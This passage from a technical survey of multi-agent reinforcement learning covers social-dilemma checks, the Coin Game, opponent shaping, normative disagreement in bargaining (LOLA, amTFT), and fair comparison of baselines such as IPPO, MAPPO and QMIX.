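where the sum runs over all the other agents j. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate.

When each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4 keeps a fraction s of its reward and passes the rest to its partner, two cooperators still get 3 each, because they swap equal amounts. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 4, keeps 4s and receives nothing from its partner, so cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4s, which means s ≤ 0.75. If the partner defects, a cooperator receives 4(1 − s), while mutual defection leaves each agent with 1, which again gives s ≤ 0.75. Cooperation is therefore stable as long as each agent keeps at most 75% of its reward, although at exactly 75% the agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

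With T = 2.5, mutual cooperation is stable even if the agents share nothing. But an agent with a defecting partner prefers to cooperate only if 2.5(1 − s) > 1, or s < 0.6. The self-interest level is therefore lower than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though an agent gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator. Fear of a partner's defection can be enough to produce a low self-interest level.

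In a gridworld, Willis and colleagues have to estimate s* by training agents. They first train one agent alone and add others one at a time, each learning from its own reward. They then lower s in steps and continue training. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best they measured. The test is demanding because the agents start with selfish policies and have to leave a bad equilibrium rather than just avoid it.

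Willis and colleagues applied the method to three Melting Pot games, with five training runs for each. In Commons Harvest, the original version of the Harvest games above, the average total rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, so the estimate lies between 0.29 and 0.33. For Cleanup it lies between 0.25 and 0.29. Seven agents play each game, and they have to give away roughly 70 to 75% of what they earn. The Cleanup estimate depends on the statistical threshold. The total was lower at s = 0.29 than at 0.25 with a p-value of 0.06, which counted as worse under the study's threshold of 0.1. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, the estimate would rise to between 0.29 and 0.33.

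SocialJax allows a rough comparison because Guo and colleagues also trained agents with several degrees of reward sharing. In Cleanup, their agents did best when they valued a co-player's reward half as much as their own, which corresponds to s = 0.25 with seven agents. This agrees with Willis and colleagues. In Harvest: Open, though, only complete sharing (s = 0.14) came within 5% of the best result. A level of s = 0.18 narrowly missed that threshold, and both values are well below 0.29. The implementations and training procedures differ, so a repository's maintainers can't simply copy a published self-interest level for a game of the same name.

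The third game, Externality Mushrooms, is not a social dilemma. Sharing slightly reduced the total reward, and the Schelling diagram showed that the group did best when one agent defected, while individual agents were mostly better off cooperating. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats the green ones, whose reward everybody shares, benefits later when others eat them too. When Willis and colleagues trained all the agents together from the start, the agents didn't learn this and ate almost only the red ones, which reward only the eater. This failure to learn caused the low scores, which looked like the result of a dilemma.

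The same failure might explain the fear that Guo and colleagues found in Mushrooms, since their defectors trained only on individual rewards. The two versions have somewhat different rules, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other.

The best total researchers have measured can also be far below what is possible. In Commons Harvest, one agent playing alone collected more than seven agents together did with complete sharing, so all seven would have earned more if six had stood idle in an empty corner.

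### The Coin Game

The Coins environment in SocialJax is a version of the Coin Game, which researchers often use to test reciprocity, meaning cooperating with those who cooperate and not with those who don't. Two agents, each assigned a colour, move around a grid and pick up coins of either colour. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Both agents gain if they collect only their own coins, but their rewards average zero if they both collect every coin they can.

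An agent that retaliates gives its partner a reason not to take its coins. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), for example, some test partners respond to a single wrong coin by taking every coin they can for the next 100 steps. *LOQA* (2024) tests its agents with partners that always cooperate and partners that always defect. LOQA's agents cooperated with each other and averaged −0.05 against the defectors, so they gained from cooperation without being easy to exploit.

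Results from different papers may not be comparable because the rules of the game vary. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a penalty of 3 instead of 2, so two agents that take everything would do better not to play. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) gives no numerical comparison with earlier work because it uses a reimplementation of the game. Stastny and colleagues made an asymmetric version to study disagreement about how to cooperate.

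The main published criticism comes from Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Opponent shaping means acting in a way that influences what the other agent learns. Khan and colleagues trained several methods to do this and paired each with new agents that were still learning. The average rewards per episode in the Coin Game were:

| Method | Own reward | Learner's reward | Sum |
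|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd (no memory) | 5.44 | −4.17 | 1.27 |
| Shaper (memory within and across episodes) | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 |
| M-FOS (memory, trained by an evolutionary method) | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |

Good Shepherd, which has no memory, did as well as Shaper, even though retaliation seems to require remembering what the partner did. Khan and colleagues explain that the current position often reveals past actions. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, the agents have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, so one of them was after a coin that wasn't its own. Memory did help in a gridworld version of Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, where Shaper gained 0.14 per episode and Good Shepherd gained nothing.

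They also found that an experienced agent could stop a beginner from learning by reaching all the coins first. A high score against learners may therefore reflect speed. The sums in the table also show that the two methods with the highest scores of their own left their partners with heavy losses. A researcher who reported only the first column would rank the least cooperative results highest.

The criticism shows that success in the Coin Game isn't evidence of memory. The agents may still be reciprocating, because an agent can respond to a defection while its traces are visible. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) lists this as a limitation of its own evaluation and names STORM, a set of gridworld games that test shaping over longer periods, as the next step. The Coin Game is still in use. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping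 in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a tournament with four repeated payoff-table games.

### Which policies count as cooperative

Guo and colleagues found that an agent in the Coin Game does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates, even though the rules suggest greed, since the agent could take the partner's coins as well as its own and the partner would bear the loss. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) reports the opposite result for two variants in which the agents have unequal opportunities. In those variants, both types of agent earned more by defecting as cooperation became more common.

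The changed rules may account for this, but the two papers also produced their cooperators differently. *Fairness over Equality* made agents cooperative by restricting which coins they could collect, whereas Guo and colleagues trained theirs on a shared reward. If selfishly trained agents are slow collectors, or if cooperators react when someone takes their coins, a diagram can fail to show greed that the rules allow.

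This is the main weakness of all these checks. They compare two sets of policies, and the verdict depends on which policies the researchers labelled cooperative. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so that they have to choose thresholds. In Cleanup alone, three groups of researchers have used different labels:

| Study | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
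| Hughes and colleagues | Received a small extra reward for the group's success | Could not clean during training |
| Guo and colleagues | Trained on a shared reward | Trained on their own reward and cleaned very little |
| Willis and colleagues | Trained with reward sharing at the estimated s* | Trained on their own reward, and cleaned but usually waited for more pollution |

All three found a social dilemma, which is better evidence than any one of the diagrams alone. Few other environments have been checked this thoroughly. Newer versions can also be harder to check. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of Cleanup that draws its hidden rules from more than 57 million possible sets, so a diagram for one set may not hold for the rest.

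Even a well-supported result applies only to the policies compared. An environment may pass the check and still be easy for agents that can retaliate, because the threat of retaliation can give each agent a reason to cooperate, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Maintainers can at least train a new agent on its own reward in a group of fixed cooperators, instead of relying on one set of ready-made defectors. If the new agent earns more than a cooperator would in its place, and the others earn less, the environment contains greed with respect to those cooperators. If the agent finds no such advantage, it may have failed to learn, as the agents in Externality Mushrooms did.

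## Adding problems in which agents disagree about what cooperation means

An environment can pass the check for a social dilemma and still have a single cooperative outcome that all agents accept. Stastny and colleagues contrast such environments with many real situations, in which the parties want to cooperate but prefer different agreements. Governments may all want a climate treaty but disagree about who should cut emissions. The two sides of a lawsuit may both prefer a settlement to a trial but disagree about the amount.

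The problem is most serious for systems that different people train separately. Two companies might each train a negotiating agent, and the agents might first meet in a real negotiation. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, compares such agents to a house buyer who can't go above $16,000 and a seller who can't go below $19,000. The sale falls through even if a price in between would have suited both.

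The draft names Gathering, Wolfpack and the Coin Game as environments without this problem. Cleanup is less clear, because agents that all want to cooperate could still disagree about whose turn it is to clean. But the rules treat all agents alike, so taking equal turns is an obvious solution.

### Why symmetry makes agreement easier

A two-player game is symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs (a, b) that the agents can reach, they can also reach (b, a). The version of Bach or Stravinsky that pays (3, 2) or (2, 3) is symmetric, and the agents can resolve their disagreement by flipping a shared fair coin to choose between the two outcomes.

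A welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by combining all agents' payoffs. It is impartial if swapping the agents' payoffs doesn't change the ranking. Here the payoffs sum to 5 whichever concert the agents attend, so a rule that maximises the sum ranks the coin toss equally with either concert. The toss also gives the largest minimum payoff (2.5 instead of 2) and the largest product (6.25 instead of 6). Two agents that follow different impartial rules can therefore both accept it.

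Impartiality also rules out some demands in asymmetric games. Suppose the two equilibria have payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11), and the second agent insists on the latter because it gets 1 more. An impartial rule ranks (1, 11) equally with (11, 1), and both agents do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1). So no impartial rule that favours improvements for everybody can pick (1, 11).

Symmetry helps only if the agents can use it. Stastny and colleagues note that LOLA, one of the two learning methods they test, would fail in the symmetric game too unless someone modified it.

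### One game with three defensible answers

Their main example changes the payoffs so that the game is no longer symmetric:

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Agent 1, in the rows, prefers B, and agent 2 prefers S. If a shared coin selects B with probability p, agent 1 expects 2 + 2p and agent 2 expects 2 − p. Three common welfare functions give three different answers:

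| Welfare function | Both choose B | Both choose S | Shared fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sum of payoffs | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian: smallest payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash: product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

The product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = ½, so the fair coin, with payoffs of (3, 1.5), is the best possible coin under the Nash rule. A fourth rule, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each agent the same fraction of its highest possible payoff. It also selects the fair coin, since 3 is three quarters of 4 and 1.5 is three quarters of 2.

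If agent 1 follows the utilitarian rule and agent 2 the egalitarian one, agent 1 chooses B, agent 2 chooses S, and both get nothing. If they swap rules, each chooses the other's favourite concert, and both again get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning that the agents learned to follow incompatible welfare functions. It can happen even when neither agent is selfish.

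Everyone could avoid this disagreement by adopting the same rule, but each rule has a drawback. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules assume that researchers can compare one agent's reward with another's. If agent 2's designer measured rewards in units a third the size, the outcomes would become (4, 3) at B and (2, 6) at S. S would then have the larger sum and B the larger minimum, the reverse of before. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules don't need this assumption. But under the Nash rule an agent can end up worse off when there is more to share, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice can change when an unchosen option is removed.

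All these rules except the utilitarian one also depend on what each agent gets if they fail to agree, which is zero in this example. If agent 2 could fall back on a payoff of 0.5, the Nash rule would select p = ¼ and give payoffs of (2.5, 1.75). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers have to specify this fallback and usually leave it implicit. A repository should publish it with the game.

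### LOLA

Stastny and colleagues tested two methods that had succeeded in social dilemmas. The first is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from the 2017 paper of the same name by Foerster, Chen and colleagues. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed, whereas a LOLA agent accounts for its partner's learning and tries to influence it.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' values. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a value rises fastest. At each update, agent 1 does the following:

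1. It predicts the partner's next learning step, Δθ₂ = η ∇θ₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the size of the step.
2. It estimates its own value after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇θ₂V₁.
3. It works out how a change in θ₁ would affect this estimate, both directly and by altering Δθ₂.
4. It updates its policy with step size δ:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇θ₁V₁ + δη (∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂.

Without the last term, this is the ordinary learner's update. That term favours changes that push the partner's learning in a direction that benefits agent 1. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that answers defection with defection gives its partner a reason to learn to cooperate.

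Foerster and colleagues used a version of that game in which mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and ordinary learners −1.98. LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's parameters from its behaviour.

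*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent, because each agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner even when both use LOLA. LOLA's lack of a welfare function matters more for bargaining. Each agent pursues its own reward, and if several cooperative outcomes are stable, different training runs can settle on different ones.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

The second method, amTFT, extends tit-for-tat to games in which no single action counts as defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, construct such an agent in two stages. First, they train a cooperative pair of policies on the sum of both agents' rewards and a defecting pair on individual rewards. Then, during play, the agent switches between its cooperative and defecting policies:

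1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent calculates a debit, the amount the partner gained by doing so. It can estimate this by simulating the game many times from the partner's actual action and many times from the cooperative one.
3. It adds up the debits. While the total is below a threshold, it continues to cooperate.
4. Once the total passes the threshold, it plays the defecting policy for k steps, where k is long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then resets the total and returns to cooperation.

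The threshold allows for estimation errors. A higher one prevents unjust punishment but lets the partner get away with more.

In the Coin Game, amTFT agents earned an average of 63 with each other, compared with 68 for unconditional cooperators and 2 for defectors. An amTFT agent's partner earned 33 more by cooperating than by defecting, while an unconditional cooperator's partner earned 41 less by cooperating.

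Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies divide the gains the same way. They acknowledged that otherwise the agents would also have to agree on a division, and left that problem for later work. Stastny and colleagues addressed this problem by replacing the sum of rewards with any welfare function w, and called the result amTFT(w).

The debit calculation shows why such an agent gets stuck in the asymmetric concert game. A utilitarian agent 1 chooses B and expects B in return. If agent 2 chooses S, it gets 0 instead of 1, so its debit is −1. Agent 1 doesn't count this as defection because agent 2 has hurt itself, so it neither punishes agent 2 nor changes its own choice. An egalitarian agent 2 calculates a debit of −2 for agent 1 and responds the same way. The two can therefore choose different concerts in every round without either detecting a problem.

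### Results in four environments

Stastny and colleagues trained both kinds of agent in four environments:

| Environment | Do agents gain by defecting? | Do they disagree about the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

The last environment was designed for the study. Two coins appear on the grid at once. The agents can collect the cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together, and only the agent of the matching colour can take the disagreement coin. The total reward is highest if the agents always take the cooperation coin, but one of them then benefits more than the other. A rule that favours equality lets the disadvantaged agent take a disagreement coin occasionally, which can look like defection to an agent that follows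 the utilitarian rule.

They used the utilitarian rule and an inequality-averse rule for amTFT. The inequality-averse rule adds up the rewards and subtracts a penalty for differences between them. They chose this rule mainly because standard reinforcement learning can optimise it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from different training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, cross-play reduced cooperation slightly if the agents followed the same welfare function and severely if they followed different ones. The March 2021 working draft gives average payoffs per round for the repeated concert game, over 40 training runs:

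| Method and pairing | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequality-averse, same or different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most LOLA pairs learned to choose B every time, to choose S every time, or to alternate, for payoffs of about (4, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 1.5), respectively. When LOLA agents from different runs played each other, their payoffs fell by about half. They did slightly worse than two agents that each tossed their own coin every round, which would match half the time and average (1.5, 0.75).

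The (0, 0) result for amTFT is almost inevitable, since one agent was trained to choose B and the other to choose S. The experiment also shows that amTFT does not resolve this mismatch, even though it is designed to punish, forgive and return to cooperation.

In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, whether agents with different welfare functions cooperate can depend on which position each one takes. The study scores cooperation from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best result under one of the welfare functions in use. Two utilitarian amTFT agents from different runs scored 0.82, and two inequality-averse ones scored 0.95. A utilitarian agent in the first position and an inequality-averse one in the second scored only 0.12, but the score was 0.92 when the inequality-averse agent was first.

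In the first case, each agent probably followed the rule that favoured it, and the two punished each other over the disputed coins. In the second, each probably followed the rule that favoured its partner, so neither had much reason to punish the other. Averaging the two scores would give 0.52, which describes neither case.

The LOLA evidence from this game is weak. Nearly all runs ended close to the egalitarian outcome, and the few that the researchers labelled "utilitarian" were only a little nearer the utilitarian outcome. Pairing the two groups caused little additional failure.

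They also discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins, and amTFT runs in the concert game that were trained on the utilitarian rule but learned the egalitarian outcome. This makes the comparison between rules cleaner, but a developer who didn't notice that an amTFT run had learned the wrong outcome would deploy an agent with a norm they didn't intend. They selected training settings by self-play results, which may have enlarged the gap between self-play and cross-play.

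### Agents that can change their norm

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one norm. In their definition, a norm consists of the policies that comply with it, a rule for detecting deviations, and a punishment policy. An agent is norm-adaptive if it chooses between norms based on what it has observed.

Their version of amTFT has a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one of them and observes its partner. If the partner's behaviour fits another welfare function in the set, the agent doesn't treat it as defection and picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them.

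When two flexible agents share two rules and each picks one at random, they match half the time, so on average they fail once before they agree. With ten shared rules, they would fail nine times on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rules the partner is more likely to follow.

In the concert game, cooperation failed only if the two agents had no rule in common. In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent could also follow the utilitarian rule, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent was the one that could follow both rules. One flexible agent is enough to prevent most of the loss, which is useful because a developer controls only one of the two.

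### Why flexibility can be exploited

The drawback is that a stubborn partner can get its way. The working draft illustrates this with a protocol in which agents announce the welfare functions they are willing to follow. If their lists overlap, a random choice from the overlap decides. Otherwise each plays its own favourite. For the concert game, the average payoffs were:

| | Agent 2 announces utilitarian | Agent 2 announces inequality-averse | Agent 2 announces both |
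|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 announces utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Agent 1 announces inequality-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 announces both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents announce both rules, they get (3, 1.5). But agent 1 can then raise its payoff to 4 by announcing only the utilitarian rule, and agent 2 can raise its own to 2 by announcing only the inequality-averse one. If both do this, they get nothing. The agents still disagree, now about who should be flexible. In a pure coordination game, announcing every option doesn't lower an agent's payoff, because it gets the same payoff whichever one the partner picks.

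Whether it is better for an agent to be flexible depends on the partners it expects. Suppose agent 2's partner insists on the utilitarian rule with probability q and otherwise announces both rules. Agent 2 earns an average of q + 1.5(1 − q) by announcing both rules and 2(1 − q) by insisting on the inequality-averse rule, so announcing both is better if q is above one third. The threshold is the same for agent 1.

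The appendix to the 2021 paper shows that cleverer design can't remove the conflict entirely. Suppose agent 1 has a policy that makes (4, 1) an equilibrium and agent 2 has one that makes (2, 2) an equilibrium. By the definition of equilibrium, agent 2 can't earn more than 1 per round against agent 1's policy, and agent 1 can't earn more than 2 against agent 2's. When these two policies meet, the agents can get at most (2, 1), even if they can communicate. If agent 1 accommodated egalitarian partners by letting them earn 1.5, cooperation would be more robust, but agent 2 would no longer have a reason to accept (4, 1), so agent 1 would be exploitable.

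Actual results can be far below that limit if the agents punish deviations. In the concert game, agent 1 does the most damage by continuing to choose B, which is also what it does when it sincerely believes that B is best. The same is true of agent 2 and S. Neither agent can tell from the other's choices alone whether the other is punishing it or disagrees about which option is best.

This exploitation is limited, however. An agent whose set contains only the utilitarian and inequality-averse rules gives its partner no more than the partner would get under one of those rules, so agent 1 still gets at least 2 and agent 2 at least 1 from a partner that follows either rule. These losses are modest compared with complete failure, which supports the draft's view that flexibility can be reasonable even though it isn't an equilibrium.

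### What the experiments leave out

All the experiments have two agents. With three or more, some could reach an agreement that excludes the others. The agents also know each other's rewards exactly. In practice, a negotiator may exaggerate how much it needs a particular outcome, which can manipulate a welfare function that relies on reported rewards. Finally, the agents share a correct model of the environment, so they never disagree about the facts.

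Stastny and colleagues hand-wrote the list of welfare functions that their agents choose from, as well as the switching procedure. They suggest training agents to discuss which principles a fair agreement should satisfy, but their experiments don't show whether agents could learn to do that.

### Later bargaining environments

Newer environments relax some of these assumptions. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a game in which two players divide a pool of items and neither knows how much the other values each item. The game is symmetric because both players draw their valuations in the same way, but in any one episode they may value the items very differently, so an even split can be wasteful.

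Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, study turn-taking in groups of up to ten agents. In their Honey-Jar Game, an agent that reaches the honey alone gets the full reward. If several but not all agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, and if all of them do, nobody gets anything. The agents used Q-learning, a basic method that estimates the value of each action. The division of rewards among them often scored above 0.9 on a conventional fairness scale, yet they took turns less regularly than agents that moved at random, scoring 34 to 74% below the random level on one measure of alternation.

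The two findings are compatible because fairness scores add up rewards over time. If one agent takes the honey for fifty rounds and the other for the next fifty, they get equal totals without taking turns. The game is symmetric and turn-taking is the obvious fair solution, so the result shows that symmetry alone doesn't lead simple learners to take turns. The study used Q-learning as a minimal baseline, and more capable methods might do better.

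Researchers have also tested language models in such games. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 failed to match a partner that alternated between the two options in the Battle of the Sexes, another name for Bach or Stravinsky. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which also tested models that are now old, Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination in repeated play, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

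In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that language models tended to cooperate in a resource-sharing game and a market game, and that reasoning about fairness was central to their cooperation. The results depended on the prompt and the model. Reasoning about fairness helps only if both agents reach compatible ideas of what is fair, and Stastny and colleagues' argument is a reason to test this with agents from different developers.

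Negotiation games raise a further difficulty, because a high agreement rate can hide losses from delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over supply contracts with private information and agreed in 98.9% of cases. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for a calculated rational benchmark. After losses from delay were counted, the models kept only 66.2% of the possible gains, while the benchmark kept 96.4%.

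*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) provides an open-source trading game and a method for calculating the largest possible total gain. Humans, language models and Bayesian agents could reach similar totals in different ways. Humans made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and Bayesian agents often rejected them.

*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) adds negotiation to a long game of territorial conquest in which players have different and changing information. Such a game is closer to real diplomacy than a payoff table, but it is harder to tell whether an alliance failed because of deception, bad planning or disagreement about fairness.

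Even the order of moves can make a negotiation asymmetric. In the standard model, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay multiplies its value by a factor γ. The first proposer gets a share of 1/(1 + γ), or about 53% if γ is 0.9. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that training can't remove this advantage. Maintainers should therefore let the agents swap positions and record who moved first.

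### Deciding whether a game belongs in this category

Maintainers can base a practical test on the working draft's definition of such problems. They can train pairs of agents on at least two impartial welfare functions, with both agents in a pair sharing a function, and check whether the payoffs differ and whether each agent prefers a different outcome. They can then pair agents trained on different functions. If another available outcome would have been better for both agents, the game contains a bargaining problem that they fail to solve.

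The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the first step because the rules in the draft all select mutual cooperation. The asymmetric concert game passes every step and takes almost no compute to run, so it is a sensible first addition to a repository. The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game passes with amTFT, but with LOLA the payoffs under the two rules barely differ. As with the check for a social dilemma, a negative result may be due to the training method, so maintainers should try a second method before rejecting a game.

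## Making comparisons between algorithms fair

LOLA and amTFT agents learn from different information. A LOLA agent uses its partner's parameters, or an estimate of them, while an amTFT agent trains on both agents' rewards and may simulate the game during play. If either does better than an agent that uses only its own observations and rewards, the extra information may be the reason. Longer training, a larger network or more careful tuning could also produce the advantage. Researchers who compare two methods should keep these factors equal where they can and report any remaining differences.

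The differences that matter depend on how the methods work. Most published comparisons use baselines from three families: independent learning, policy gradients with a central critic, and value decomposition.

### Independent learning

An independent learner runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL), agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ and then acts as well as it can. It learns as follows:

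1. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one.
2. It stores each step in a replay buffer, a memory of past play.
3. It draws stored steps at random and moves each estimate towards rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′), the reward it got plus the discounted value of its best next action.

A replay buffer lets an agent learn from each step many times. But it also stores experience with partners whose policies have since changed, so the agent partly learns to respond to behaviour that no longer occurs.

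IPPO discards its experience after a few updates. Each agent has a policy network and a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come:

1. The agents play a batch of games with their current policies.
2. For each step, the agent computes an advantage, in its simplest form A = rᵢ + γV(hᵢ′) − V(hᵢ), where V is the critic's estimate. A positive advantage means that the step went better than expected.
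3. The agent makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.
4. It limits how far one batch can change the policy. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, the agent maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where clip keeps ρ between the two bounds.

With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. Methods like IPPO are on-policy, meaning they learn only from recent play, while methods with a replay buffer are off-policy.

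### A critic that sees the whole game

MAPPO changes only the critic, which receives the full state or all the agents' observations during training. Each policy still uses only its own agent's history.

Multi-Robot Warehouse, in which robots fetch shelves through narrow passages, shows why a centralized critic helps. When a robot enters a passage while another comes the other way out of its sight, an IPPO critic can't distinguish this from an empty passage, so its estimate is an average of the two cases. MAPPO's critic can distinguish them, which makes the advantage depend less on luck and more on what the robot did. In the smallest warehouse with four robots, Papoudakis and colleagues measured an average return of 31.8 for IPPO and 49.4 for MAPPO. With two robots, which rarely block each other, the returns were 20.2 and 21.2.

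### Splitting the team's value

VDN and QMIX extend Q-learning to teams with a common reward. VDN works like this:

1. Each agent estimates its own Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ).
2. The training program adds the estimates: Q_tot = Q₁ + … + Qₙ.
3. It moves Q_tot towards r + γ max Q_tot′, where r is the team's reward and Q_tot′ is the sum at the next step. The correction passes back into every agent's network, which is how the agents learn who contributed what.
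4. During play, each agent takes the action with its own highest Qᵢ. A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so these separate choices also maximise Q_tot.

QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights depend on the state, so an agent's estimate can count more in some states than in others. The weights can't be negative, so Q_tot never falls when one agent's estimate rises, and step 4 still works.

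Both methods assume that the best action for one agent doesn't depend on what the others do at the same moment. The climbing game breaks this assumption:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **a2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a3** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

For the row agent, a3 is the best reply to b1 and the worst reply to b2. If the agents try all nine pairs equally often, the best-fitting sum ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff. The averages are 3.7, −7.7 and −6.3 for a1, a2 and a3, and −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 for b1, b2 and b3, so the agents choose a1 and b3 and get 5. The column agent can then switch to b2 for a payoff of 6, and the row agent can follow by switching to a2 for 7, after which neither can gain by switching alone.

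Papoudakis and colleagues had agents play this game 25 times per episode, for a maximum return of 275. Their nine algorithms averaged between 170 and 195, close to the 175 that agents earn by choosing the payoff of 7 every time. Independent learners and central critics did no better than VDN and QMIX, so the rigid sum is not the main obstacle in this game.

### The 2021 comparison on 25 tasks

The climbing game and five versions of a similar payoff table made up six of the 25 tasks in that study, which appeared at a conference in 2021. The others were four MPE games, five SMAC maps, seven versions of Level-Based Foraging and three warehouses. One task from each of these four groups shows how much the ranking varied:

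| Task (average return) | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE: Tag | 22.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| SMAC: MMM2 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Foraging: 15×15 grid, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Warehouse: smallest, 4 robots | 0.7 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs frequent rewards, which the warehouse doesn't provide. But they also gave on-policy methods ten times as many environment steps (40 million versus 4 million in the warehouse), arguing that these methods use each step less often and run no slower. The last row of the table therefore compares methods trained on very different amounts of experience.

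Later results help separate the two explanations. In 2025, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced PyMARLzoo+, an extension of EPyMARL, and trained every method for 40 million steps in harder versions of the warehouse. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, MAPPO scored 17.1 and QMIX still scored zero, so a lack of steps probably doesn't fully explain QMIX's failure. QPLEX, a more flexible value decomposition method, scored 11.7, which counts against the broader claim about value decomposition methods as a whole.

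### Why the baselines don't carry over to mixed-motive games

VDN and QMIX need a single reward to divide. In a mixed-motive game there is none, unless someone combines the agents' rewards, and combining them changes the game. Agents Lab's *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of EPyMARL that accepts one reward per agent and adds them up. If a user loads the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agents actually train on this game:

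| Reward to each agent | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 6 | 5 |
| **D** | 5 | 2 |

When the agents' rewards are summed, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so the dilemma disappears. The asymmetric concert game, which pays (4, 1) for B and (2, 2) for S, becomes a team task that pays 5 for B and 4 for S, and the agents' interests no longer conflict. A high score for QMIX in either game would show only that it can maximise the total reward.

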